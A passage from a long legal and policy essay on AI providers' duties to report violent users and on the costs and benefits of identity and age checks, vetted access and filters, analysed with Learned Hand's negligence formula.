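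No court has yet said which of these steps a provider must take. Under Learned Hand's formula, failing to take the least burdensome steps is hard to excuse. If a company's own system flags plans for a shooting, a ten-minute review is a tiny burden compared with the possible harm. The burden of reporting users to the police includes the harm to people wrongly reported, and in the invented example about 1,000 people would be wrongly reported after one round of review.

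### Does liability for knowledge reward not looking?

OpenAI's critics in the Tumbler Ridge cases rely heavily on what the company found. If courts impose a duty only on providers that have flagged and read a conversation, lawyers may advise providers to stop reading conversations to avoid that duty. Lior recognises this danger but argues that courts would probably not accept wilful blindness (deliberate ignorance) as an excuse.

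Her answer covers only part of the problem. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing that a fact very probably exists and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A provider that switches off its violence detector after a run of alarming results would fit that definition. A provider that never built a detector, or that encrypts conversations so its own staff can't read them, can cite privacy as an honest reason.

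Experience with another reporting law suggests the worry is realistic. US online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, but the statute expressly doesn't require them to search for it. In 2023, according to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, Facebook made more than 17 million reports and Apple made 267. Apple scanned far less of what its customers stored, partly for privacy reasons, and the law did not penalise it for that.

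Ordinary negligence offers a stronger reply than wilful blindness does, because a company can be careless without knowing about the danger. If a reasonable provider of a popular chatbot would monitor for plans to kill people, a provider that doesn't is in breach. Joshi makes a version of this argument when she complains that nobody at OpenAI reviewed the gunman's conversations. But courts would first have to accept a duty to monitor, which is a bigger step than accepting a duty to act on what the company has already read. Monitoring would also increase the surveillance that Lior wants to avoid.

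A legislature could reduce the incentive more directly by protecting companies that look for signs of danger. California's statute for therapists is a possible model because it specifies what they must do to avoid liability. A similar rule for AI could protect a provider that reviews serious flags promptly and reports credible threats in good faith, even if it sometimes judges wrongly.

### Reporting laws in Canada, the United States and Europe

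Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. The bill would enact a Digital Safety Act and a Digital Safety Commission of Canada Act (Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026)). The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that it would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis intervention protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. A protocol for violence might mean anything from a helpline message to a call to the police. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a Canadian AI safety organisation, said the bill's effectiveness would depend on how such details are worked out. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

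California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the law is about catastrophes and loss of control over a model, so one person's plan to attack a school would not normally qualify. The crisis rules in California's and New York's companion chatbot laws protect suicidal users, not the people a user threatens.

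Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, wants mandatory reporting, and told NPR that the company's failure to contact the authorities hadn't surprised him. CIPPIC makes a related point by comparing AI companies with banks, which don't set their own thresholds for reporting suspicious transactions. But banks risk a penalty for failing to report and hardly ever for reporting too much, and US financial institutions now file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year. An AI company under the same pressure would probably report many more of the 1,000 harmless people in the example to the police.

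Geist prefers greater transparency to more police reporting. If companies published their thresholds and the number of accounts they flag, review and refer, outsiders could at least judge whether a rule like OpenAI's old one was too strict. But publication would not help a particular victim, and somebody would still have to set the threshold.

The EU's Digital Services Act might already require chatbot providers to report some threats. Under Article 18, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The duty covers both past crimes and likely future ones, and the danger doesn't have to be imminent. The Act also rules out any general obligation to monitor users. It is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service, because hosting means storing information that users provide, and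 a chatbot generates half of the conversation. The user's own messages, where a threat would normally appear, fit the definition better.

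## What do identity and age checks on AI users achieve, and what do they cost?

A ban for violence achieves little if the user can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. A provider could make that harder by asking everyone for a passport, but then people who want a recipe or have an embarrassing medical question would have to show one too. Anthropic and OpenAI instead ask for documents mainly when an account looks suspicious, when the user may be a child, or when someone wants help with work that could be dangerous if misused.

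### Who has to prove what

Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026. A spokesperson said at the time that they applied to a small number of cases where activity suggested fraud or abuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, gives a broader set of triggers, including access to "certain capabilities", routine "platform integrity checks" and other safety and compliance measures.

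The user must have a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card to hand, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, student cards or digital licences. It has also begun to verify organisations, which must give their legal name, address and registration number.

Persona, a company that checks identities for other businesses, collects and holds the images. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can view them on Persona's systems, for example when a user appeals, but says it doesn't copy them or train its models on them. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, the data can include the document's number and a facial geometry template, a set of facial measurements that some laws treat as biometric data. The policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and applies only to consumer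 accounts (Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*). Other agreements govern the data of business customers and developers.

Everyone who signs up for Claude must confirm that they are at least 18, but according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, only users who show signs of being younger have to prove their age. Anthropic disables these users' accounts until they pass a check by Yoti, an age verification company. They can take a selfie, from which Yoti's software estimates their age, submit an identity document, or use Yoti's own app. Yoti then deletes the images and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed.

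OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT, so it tries to identify them. It began rolling out age prediction on January 20, 2026 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system uses the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they are active and the age of the account. It can override the date of birth the user gave. Android Authority reported that if the system can't determine a user's age, it treats them as under 18.

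Users whom the system takes for minors keep their accounts but get a version that limits violent and sexual material, as well as content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. The limits on beauty and dieting content could help the fourteen-year-old who asks for pictures of herself looking thinner. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version can leave it by sending Persona a selfie or an identity document, which Persona deletes within seven days. OpenAI receives the person's age or date of birth but not the images.

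### Verified access for security and biology work

A filter that blocks explanations of how a cyberattack works also obstructs the people trying to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI has responded by focusing less on restricting what its models do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams access.

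The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers above ordinary access, with stricter requirements for more capable models. Members of the lower tier, Blue, get fewer refusals from some models when they analyse malicious software or investigate a break-in. The higher tier, Red, is for advanced tests of an organisation's defences, and individuals can't apply for it. Only Red members get fewer refusals from OpenAI's strongest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval.

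Besides an applicant's name, OpenAI considers the intended use, the risk and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Approved users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and can't pass their access on to customers. Some requests are still refused, even for Red.

Individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is the one signing in (OpenAI). The key is a sensible precaution because a thief who took over a vetted account would also get its privileges.

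OpenAI announced a similar programme for biology alongside GPT-5 in August 2025. Vetted life-science researchers could apply for a less restricted version of the model. Anthropic also exempts some vetted customers from its biological filters, so that a vaccine laboratory, for example, can ask about viruses without the filters blocking its questions.

| Check | Who faces it | What they must provide | If they fail or refuse |
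|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's age statement | Everyone who signs up for Claude | Their word that they are 18 or over | No account |
| Anthropic's age check | Users who seem to be under 18 | A selfie, an identity document or Yoti's app | The account stays disabled |
| Anthropic's identity check | Users of certain capabilities, and accounts that safety or compliance checks pick out | A physical identity document, sometimes with a live selfie | They can retry, then ask staff for help |
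| OpenAI's age prediction | ChatGPT consumer accounts, unless the user has already verified their age | Nothing | They get the teen version until they prove their age |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, for individuals | People who want fewer refusals in security work | A paid plan, a security key and an identity check | They keep ordinary access |

Researchers and companies first proposed identity checks in AI for a much smaller group of customers than everyone who uses it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggested that the US government require firms that rent out computing power to identify customers who use enough of it to train an advanced model. The firms would also keep records, report high-risk customers and cut off anyone the government named. Microsoft had already proposed something similar, and both ideas came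 from banking.

Under that proposal, companies that rent out computing power could pick out the few customers who matter without reading anything, because they already measure each customer's use for billing. Chatbot providers can't identify dangerous users this way, since a question about nerve agents takes no more computing power than a harmless one.

### What the law requires or encourages

American law has mostly encouraged age checks indirectly. Several of the protections in SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, apply only when the company knows that the user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to ask. California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 weakens that incentive. From January 2027, operating system providers must ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device, and pass an age bracket to apps. A developer that receives the bracket counts as knowing the user's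 age range. Nobody has to show a document, so a child can still get around the check with an older sibling's help.

The GUARD Act, a federal bill from October 2025, would have gone much further. As introduced, it required chatbot companies to verify every user's age and barred minors from AI companions.

Supporters of such laws rely on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law. The law required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. Justice Thomas reasoned that a state may keep such material from children, and that adults have no right to see it without first proving their age. He concluded that the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally, so it had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law serves an important interest without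 burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Kagan, dissenting, would have applied strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that no less restrictive law would achieve its aim.

*Paxton* supports an age check on a chatbot that produces pornography, but offers much less support for one on a chatbot that helps with chemistry homework. Children have a right to read most of what a general chatbot writes. In December 2025 a federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked a state law that required app stores to verify every user's age. He compared it to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door. The order is preliminary, but the comparison fits a general chatbot well.

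The decision in *Paxton* is also about checking age, not identity. The Texas statute forbids whoever performs the check to keep identifying information, but a company needs to keep some identifying information to recognise a banned user. The case also concerned a statute, rather than voluntary checks or liability imposed by a court. Anthropic and OpenAI can check users voluntarily without raising a First Amendment question. If a court held a company liable for not checking, however, it would be applying state law, so the company could raise a free-speech defence.

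Britain's Online Safety Act is narrower, requiring "highly effective" age checks on services that supply pornography. Ofcom, the regulator, has said that these services include generative tools that can produce it. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, partly because the service didn't check users' ages. OpenAI now warns that Italian users may have to provide both a selfie and an identity document.

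The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, ties user vetting to how capable a model is. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter is for providers of the most advanced models, who must reduce serious risks such as help with biological weapons. The possible measures it lists include filters, trained refusals and releasing a model in stages, for example by limiting API access to vetted users at first. Vetted access is therefore a reasonable precaution under the code, but signatories don't have to choose it, and the code doesn't suggest checking the users of an ordinary chatbot.

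The US government has applied more direct pressure. On June 12, 2026, a Commerce Department export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide (it-daily's *New Anthropic Policy*). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic restored them on July 1 and that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

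When Anthropic announced its new privacy policy that month, some users suspected the identity checks were meant to satisfy the government by keeping foreigners out. An Anthropic engineer denied any connection and said the change affected only a small subset of users. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's new ID checks for Claude won't save Fable 5* pointed out that the checks would not have kept foreigners out, because driving licences in most states don't show citizenship.

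### How often age checks are wrong

Software that estimates age from a face has improved but is still imprecise. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs in 2024. The best average error on one set of visa photographs was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 on the same photographs ten years earlier. The programs nearly always made larger errors for women than for men.

With an average error of 3.1 years, the software would estimate about 30% of 16-year-olds to be 18 or older, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. A company can reduce that share by admitting only people whose estimated age is at least 25. About 1% of 16-year-olds would then pass, but nearly four in five 22-year-olds would fail and have to show a passport. Yoti reports a much smaller average error for teenagers, a little over a year. With an error of 1.2 years and a threshold of 18, about 9% of 16-year-olds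 would still pass.

Some people also trick the software. When Britain's rules took effect in July 2025, users of the chat service Discord reported that they had passed its face scan by showing it a character from the video game *Death Stranding*.

Predicting age from behaviour does not require a camera, but OpenAI concedes that its system is "not perfect" and gives no error rate on its help page. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to age prediction* that deploying the system would help it learn which signals improve accuracy. That is a reasonable way to develop software, but it means the company was testing the system on ChatGPT's users.

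Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 10 million of them under 18, and its age check identifies 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It misses 1 million minors and puts 9 million in the teen version, along with 4.5 million adults, who make up a third of the people there. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters so much what happens to people who are misjudged. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor can still ask it to explain a tax form, while Anthropic disables a misjudged adult's account until they verify their age.

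### Bans and fraudulent accounts

The best evidence on evasion concerns companies that wanted to copy Claude, not violent users. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account.

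According to Anthropic, the developers bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic identified the campaigns through monitoring, which revealed accounts that shared payment methods, worked in coordinated bursts and sent near-identical requests. It then tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it said people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. All three depend on who the applicant claims to be, so programmes for trusted users attract impostors and need stricter checks than ordinary sign-up does.

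Requiring an identity document for each account would have made such a campaign more expensive but probably not impossible. In 2024 the news site 404 Media paid $15 for a computer-generated picture of an identity document and used one from the same service to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's check. At that price, documents for 24,000 accounts would cost $360,000, which an AI developer can afford. Anthropic's requirement of a physical document and a live selfie is harder to meet with a picture, though a reseller could pay real people to verify accounts. The check would be a much greater obstacle to a lone, angry user who has just lost his only account and tries to come back that evening.

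Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. In the later period it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every nine appeals, compared with about one for every 30 in the earlier period.

The rise in successful appeals might mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more generously. The figures can't show how many bans were wrong, because no appeal was filed for more than 96% of the banned accounts. Many of those accounts were presumably created automatically, but some must have belonged to people who gave up. The figures also don't separate users who failed an identity check from everyone else, or include the number of banned users who came back.

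### Why a verified name reveals little about intent

A man with a genuine passport who wants a nude picture of his former partner would pass any of these checks. So would most first-time offenders, because an identity document shows only what a government has recorded about someone, not what they plan to do.

Suppose that one new user in 10,000 intends to cause serious harm, and that an identity check stops a tenth of these harmful users, either by detecting a false document or by deterring them from signing up. The proportion of users who intend harm then falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11,000. The provider still has to treat every request from verified users with almost as much caution, so it can't safely remove its filters for them.

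After someone misuses a model, a verified name lets the company ban the person instead of an email address, and it gives the police a lead. Forrester, a consultancy, predicts in *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* that the checks will deter hackers and make activity easier to trace. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures showing that misuse fell after checks began.

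Professional checks reveal more because they cover the user's purpose. If a hospital's security team applies for a tool that finds software flaws, the provider can confirm that the team exists, that it has a network to defend and that its employer wants it to have the tool. But a member of the team may still be dishonest, or may use the tool on another hospital. So although OpenAI relaxes its safeguards for users who pass the background check, it still refuses some of their requests and ties their access to a named workspace or project.

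### What lawful users lose

The first drawback is the loss of anonymity. A woman who wants to leave a violent husband may have no one else she dares to ask. If the chatbot's provider has her passport on file, she has to trust the provider, its verification contractor and anyone who might obtain their records. People change what they read when they think someone is watching. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, which were legal to read, fell abruptly after June 2013, when the public learned about US internet surveillance.

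Stored identity documents also attract hackers. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor. Many of those users had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age, so the age rules had created the collection. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* that researchers had found Persona files exposed, though these weren't necessarily customers' documents.

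A stolen face scan is harder to remedy than a stolen passport, because a person can't replace their face. Constantin also raised the question of Illinois's biometric privacy law, which lets people sue companies that collect their facial geometry without written consent. Damages are $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A provider that adds face scans to reduce other liability may therefore risk being sued under this law.

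Deleting the images quickly removes much of the danger. Yoti deletes them once it has finished an age check, and Persona deletes ChatGPT users' images within seven days. Anthropic gives no fixed period for deleting them on its page about identity checks. It needs some record to recognise returning users, but that record doesn't obviously have to include a picture of their passport.

Some lawful users can't pass a document check. Researchers at the University of Maryland estimated in 2024 that about 2.6 million adult US citizens had no government photo ID. Others have ID but may be banned because of it. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes several users who said in October 2026 that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded Russian passports. One was living in New Zealand on a four-year visa and had paid for his subscription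 two days earlier. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia.

Anthropic's published rules exclude people who are physically in an unsupported country such as Russia or China, companies registered or controlled there, and those companies' employees wherever they work, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026). The rules don't mention nationality. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed opening an account from an unsupported location as a possible reason for a ban after verification.

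The users' accounts may be incomplete. Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published its report, and some people with Chinese passports had passed the check. But if the complaints are accurate, the company was using passports to estimate where people live or work, which passports don't show. The man in New Zealand could have proved his address with an electricity bill, but the check required a different document.

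Even a well-designed scheme can go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its Daybreak verification and removed access from the people affected. It apologised and invited them to reapply under its current requirements, but did not promise to readmit them (OpenAI). Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, so security researchers there have to work with a model that refuses more requests, although attackers in the same regions can look for a less restrictive one.

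### Users who move to unchecked models

That attacker may not need an account. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without passing any check. Forrester predicts that some customers will respond to identity checks by switching to providers without them or running their own models.

Better evidence comes from another industry. In 2025 David Lang and colleagues studied Google searches in US states that had introduced age checks for pornography sites. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48%. Searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose by 24%. The study measured searches, not visits, and switching websites takes far less effort than installing a language model. But people did look for a way round the check,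 and many looked for a site with fewer rules.

This affects the three people in the image generator example differently. The forager won't install anything to get his mushroom chart. The girl might move to a companion app that has no age check and no protection against requests for thinner pictures, and the check would then have made her less safe. Her best protection is a teen version that she can use without a selfie, as ChatGPT allows. The former partner is the most likely to look for an unchecked image model, and a filter on the provider's own tool would give him the same reason to look as a check would.

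For the riskiest capabilities, checking users works only while downloadable models are less capable than hosted ones. If a hosted model can find software flaws that no downloadable model can, checking its users keeps that ability from most attackers for a while, and defenders can use the time to repair their systems. Once someone releases an equally capable downloadable model, the checks mainly slow down the honest users who still go through them.

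Anthropic argues that copying shortens this period, because a model trained on Claude's answers is unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards and may spread freely if its developer publishes it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, since it competes with the companies it accuses, but the argument is sound. It also means that fraudulent accounts can undermine vetting even if the people behind them never ask Claude how to hurt anyone.

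### Does liability make companies police their customers?

Volokh argues that, as checks get cheaper, Learned Hand's formula can steadily reduce privacy without any legislature deciding to do so. When video cameras were expensive, no court expected a shop to install them, but once they were cheap, courts began to hold that a business could be negligent for not having them. He imagines a car that emails the police whenever its driver exceeds 80 miles an hour. If that feature cost almost nothing, someone hit by a speeding driver could plausibly sue the manufacturer for omitting it.

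A hosted chatbot already allows more monitoring than the car does, because every word a user types reaches the provider's computers, where software can read it. After an injury, a claimant can argue that one more check would have cost a few cents. The provider can avoid that argument next time by checking more people and keeping more records.

Some courts have refused to make businesses screen or monitor their customers. In *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), New York's highest court compared an email service to a telephone company, and nobody wants a telephone company to supervise its customers' conversations. In *Castaneda v. Olsher* (2007), a man hurt in a gang shoot-out at a mobile-home park sued the owner for renting to gang members. The California Supreme Court held that the owner had no duty to turn such tenants away. It feared that landlords would otherwise reject families because of their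 ethnicity, their clothes or their teenage sons. The complaints about Russian passports suggest that a large technology company can also judge customers by a crude sign when it can't directly check what concerns it.

Volokh's argument is strongest against a broad duty to investigate everyone and weaker against a check on a few dangerous capabilities, because most people never encounter such a check and those who do can usually see why it exists. A chemist who wants detailed help with toxic compounds probably expects someone to ask where she works. The provider can also limit the harm of wrongly rejecting someone by letting rejected applicants keep using the ordinary tool, as OpenAI does with Daybreak.

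The check can also collect less information. To keep children away from sexual role play, a provider only needs to know that the user is over 18, and Anthropic learns only this from Yoti's pass or fail result. The European Commission has been testing an app that lets people prove they are over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth. Such a system would not help a provider recognise a banned user, but most age rules don't require that.

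Even a narrow identity check can expand to more users and purposes. In April 2026, Anthropic described its checks as a response to suspected fraud and abuse. By the end of the year, it was also verifying organisations and checking users who wanted certain capabilities. Each addition may be justified, and Anthropic still describes them as "a few use cases". But Anthropic decides where the checks apply, and users who object can only appeal to Anthropic or switch to a model that doesn't require identification.

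## Where does the line fall between open access and checked access?

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves which users to check. After an injury, a jury may have to decide whether a provider checked too few users. Lawyers usually argue such questions with Learned Hand's formula. In its modern form, a precaution is required when its added cost is less than the harm it prevents.

The formula goes back to Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, an appeal about a barge that sank in New York. One issue was whether the barge's owner was partly to blame because nobody was aboard when it broke loose. Hand weighed the burden of keeping someone aboard against the probability and gravity of an accident, and decided that the owner was partly to blame. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test differed somewhat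 from the one economists now call by his name. The formula also does not bind every court. According to *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, tort law has no exclusive way of deciding which precautions are due.

### Ten million users and a hundred wrongdoers

Suppose a tool has 10 million users, 100 of whom would each use it to cause $1 million of harm. A $5 million filter that stopped 80 of them would prevent $80 million of harm, so the provider should install it.

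The provider could then check everyone's identity at $3 per user, or $30 million in total. The check would drive away 5% of users, and these 500,000 people would each lose $20 of value, adding $10 million in costs. If the check stopped 60% of the 20 wrongdoers who got past the filter, or 12 people, it would prevent $12 million of harm. This is less than the $40 million it would cost the provider and its users, so the provider does not owe the check.

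Suppose that all 20 need one risky capability that only 20,000 people use. Checking those people costs $60,000, and the 1,000 who give up lose $20,000 between them. The provider prevents the same $12 million of harm at a total cost of $80,000.

| Precautions | Cost to the provider and lawful users | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Check on everyone, no filter | $40 million | $40 million | $80 million |
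| Filter and check on everyone | $45 million | $8 million | $53 million |
| Filter only | $5 million | $20 million | $25 million |
| Filter and check on the 20,000 | $5.08 million | $8 million | $13.08 million |

The order in which a court considers the precautions can change the result. If the provider had no filter, checking everyone would stop 60 of the 100 wrongdoers and prevent $60 million of harm for $40 million, so a claimant could truthfully say the check was worth its cost. But if the provider already had a filter, the same check would prevent only $12 million of harm. The fair comparison assumes the provider has already taken the cheaper precaution, and a defendant's lawyer should insist on it.

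More serious harm also strengthens the claimant's case. With the filter in place, checking everyone becomes worthwhile once each wrongdoer would do more than about $3.3 million of damage. Even then, the narrower check, which covers only users of the risky capability, comes first. If all 20 remaining wrongdoers need that capability, checking everyone else stops no more of them. If only ten need it, the narrower check stops six. Extending it to everyone would stop six more for a further $39.9 million, which is worthwhile only if each would do more than about $6.7 million of damage.

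Most wrongdoers would pass a passport check, so the assumption that a check stops 60% of them is generous. If it stopped 10%, checking everyone would cost $40 million to prevent $2 million of harm, while the narrow check would still cost much less than the harm it prevented. A more thorough and expensive narrow check could also be worthwhile. If the provider spent $100 looking into each applicant's employer and project, and each of the 1,000 people who gave up lost $5,000 of useful work, the total cost would be $7 million, well below the $12 million of harm prevented by stopping 60% of wrongdoers.

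### What the formula leaves out

The $10 million that departing users lose is a real cost, but a court may not count it. Perry (2024) explains that the traditional test leaves out burdens that a precaution puts on other people. In one example, slowing a bus costs $50 and spares pedestrians $500 of expected harm, but it also delays the medical staff on board, which costs $480 in lost treatment. Under the traditional test, the driver would have to slow down, even though this would leave society $30 worse off.

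A court could make the same mistake with a provider. If each wrongdoer in the example would do $3 million of damage, checking everyone would prevent $36 million of harm. That is more than the provider's own cost of $30 million but less than the full cost of $40 million. A court that counted only the provider's costs would require a check that costs more than the harm it prevents.

Even the full figure leaves out the cost to users who stay but would rather not have shown their passports. If each of the remaining 9.5 million would pay $1 to avoid it, the cost rises by $9.5 million. An average of $20 may also be about right for someone who wanted a recipe but far too low for a woman secretly planning to leave a violent husband.

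Adding up costs and benefits also raises a problem of fairness, because enough small inconveniences can outweigh one ruined life, and many people reject that trade. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* defends a version of the Hand formula that considers impartiality and equality as well as the total. It argues that famous verdicts such as the one over the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a crash, conflict only with the purely additive version. For AI, considering fairness can support either checked or open access. Each victim loses far more than a typical user does, but a check that mostly excludes people without identity documents is also unfair.

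Even with the filter and the narrow check in place, eight wrongdoers still do $8 million of damage. Under negligence law, the provider owes their victims nothing because it took every precaution the law required. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* objects to this result. It would keep Hand's formula for harm between parties to a voluntary transaction, but for harm to strangers it would divide the loss according to how much each side's conduct contributed to it.

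### How much the tool adds

The formula should count only harm that the tool makes possible or worse. If half the wrongdoers in the example could have done the same damage with a search engine, every saving above falls by half.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

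The more detailed results are less reassuring. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the researchers couldn't rule out that AI doubled the chance of success.

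A provider can cite the result as evidence that its tool adds little to what a beginner could already do. The models also ran without the safety classifiers that filter dangerous requests, so the participants had freer access than the public usually does. But models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. Part of the problem was that the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A better model would make fewer of those mistakes.

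Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review the wider evidence in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and conclude that AI helps more with digital work than with physical work. When Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices on computer-based biology tasks, those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Chan and colleagues also report that critics of the laboratory trial think researchers exaggerate how much hands-on skill matters, and that these critics found recent models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from purchased DNA. People with some university training may gain more than novices because they ask better questions and can judge the answers.

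Even a modest increase in risk matters if the potential harm is large enough. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a fivefold improvement in a future version of the trial would be associated with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Suppose that such an outbreak would do $1 trillion of damage and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening in any year, and that an unchecked tool doubles that chance. The tool then adds $100 million of expected harm a year. A check that prevented 60% of that harm would be worth applying even to all 10 million users, if there were no cheaper way. But checking only the 20,000 people who use the biology capability would prevent the same amount of harm for $80,000.

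### Other facts that move the line

In the example, one in 1,000 users of the risky capability is a wrongdoer who can get past the filter, compared with one in 500,000 users of the whole tool. Checking everyone costs an average of $4 per user and prevents $1.20 of harm per user. Spending the same $4 to check a user of the risky capability prevents $600 of harm. The share of lawful use therefore matters most when a provider can separate the capability that attracts wrongdoers from the rest of the tool.

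Checks become more valuable when filters can't separate good requests from bad ones. If the filter stopped only ten of the 100 wrongdoers, a check on everyone would stop 54 of the remaining 90 and be worth its $40 million cost. Security and biology tools come closest to this situation, because attackers and defenders often make the same requests.

Marketing can change how many wrongdoers sign up. If a provider advertises a tool as a way to embarrass people and attracts ten times as many wrongdoers, 200 will get past the filter, and checking every user would prevent $120 million of harm. Stopping the advertisement would be cheaper than checking everyone, and courts have long treated encouraging wrongdoing as a reason for liability, as in the *Grokster* case about file sharing.

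When users are vulnerable, the person asking is often the one in danger, so age matters more than a verified name. The more a company aims its product at children, the less excuse it has for not finding out which users are children.

A red flag raises the probability that a particular user is dangerous. The average user represents $10 of expected harm. In the earlier example about violent threats, the chance that the user is dangerous is one in 15 once a reviewer has read the messages, which raises the expected harm to about $67,000. The provider can then justify an inquiry into that user that would be unreasonable for everyone else.

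### Four tools

Applied to the four kinds of tool that cause most of the argument, these factors lead to roughly the following division.

| Tool | Open to everyone | After a check | Closed to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Writing, advice, study and ordinary code, with filters and crisis help | Sexual conversation, after an age check | Help with planning an attack |
| Image generator | Invented scenes and ordinary edits of photographs | Nudes of invented adults, after an age check | Nudes made from photographs of real people |
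| Voice cloning | Ready-made voices from willing actors | A real person's voice, after the speaker consents | A voice whose owner has refused |
| Advanced cyber or biology capability | Explanations, and repairs to one's own code | Tests of live systems and detailed work on dangerous viruses, for vetted specialists | Attacks on other people's systems, and weapons |

Access to a general chatbot should be almost entirely open. Only a tiny share of its users are dangerous, and they could do most of what it helps them with in other ways. The provider still has to respond to red flags.

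For the image generator, the important line runs between the first and last columns, because the former partner in the holiday picture example would pass an identity check. A user might have an innocent reason to undress a photograph of herself, and a live selfie could prove that she is the person in it. But she loses little if the tool refuses, and the rival tools that refused what Grok allowed are useful without that feature.

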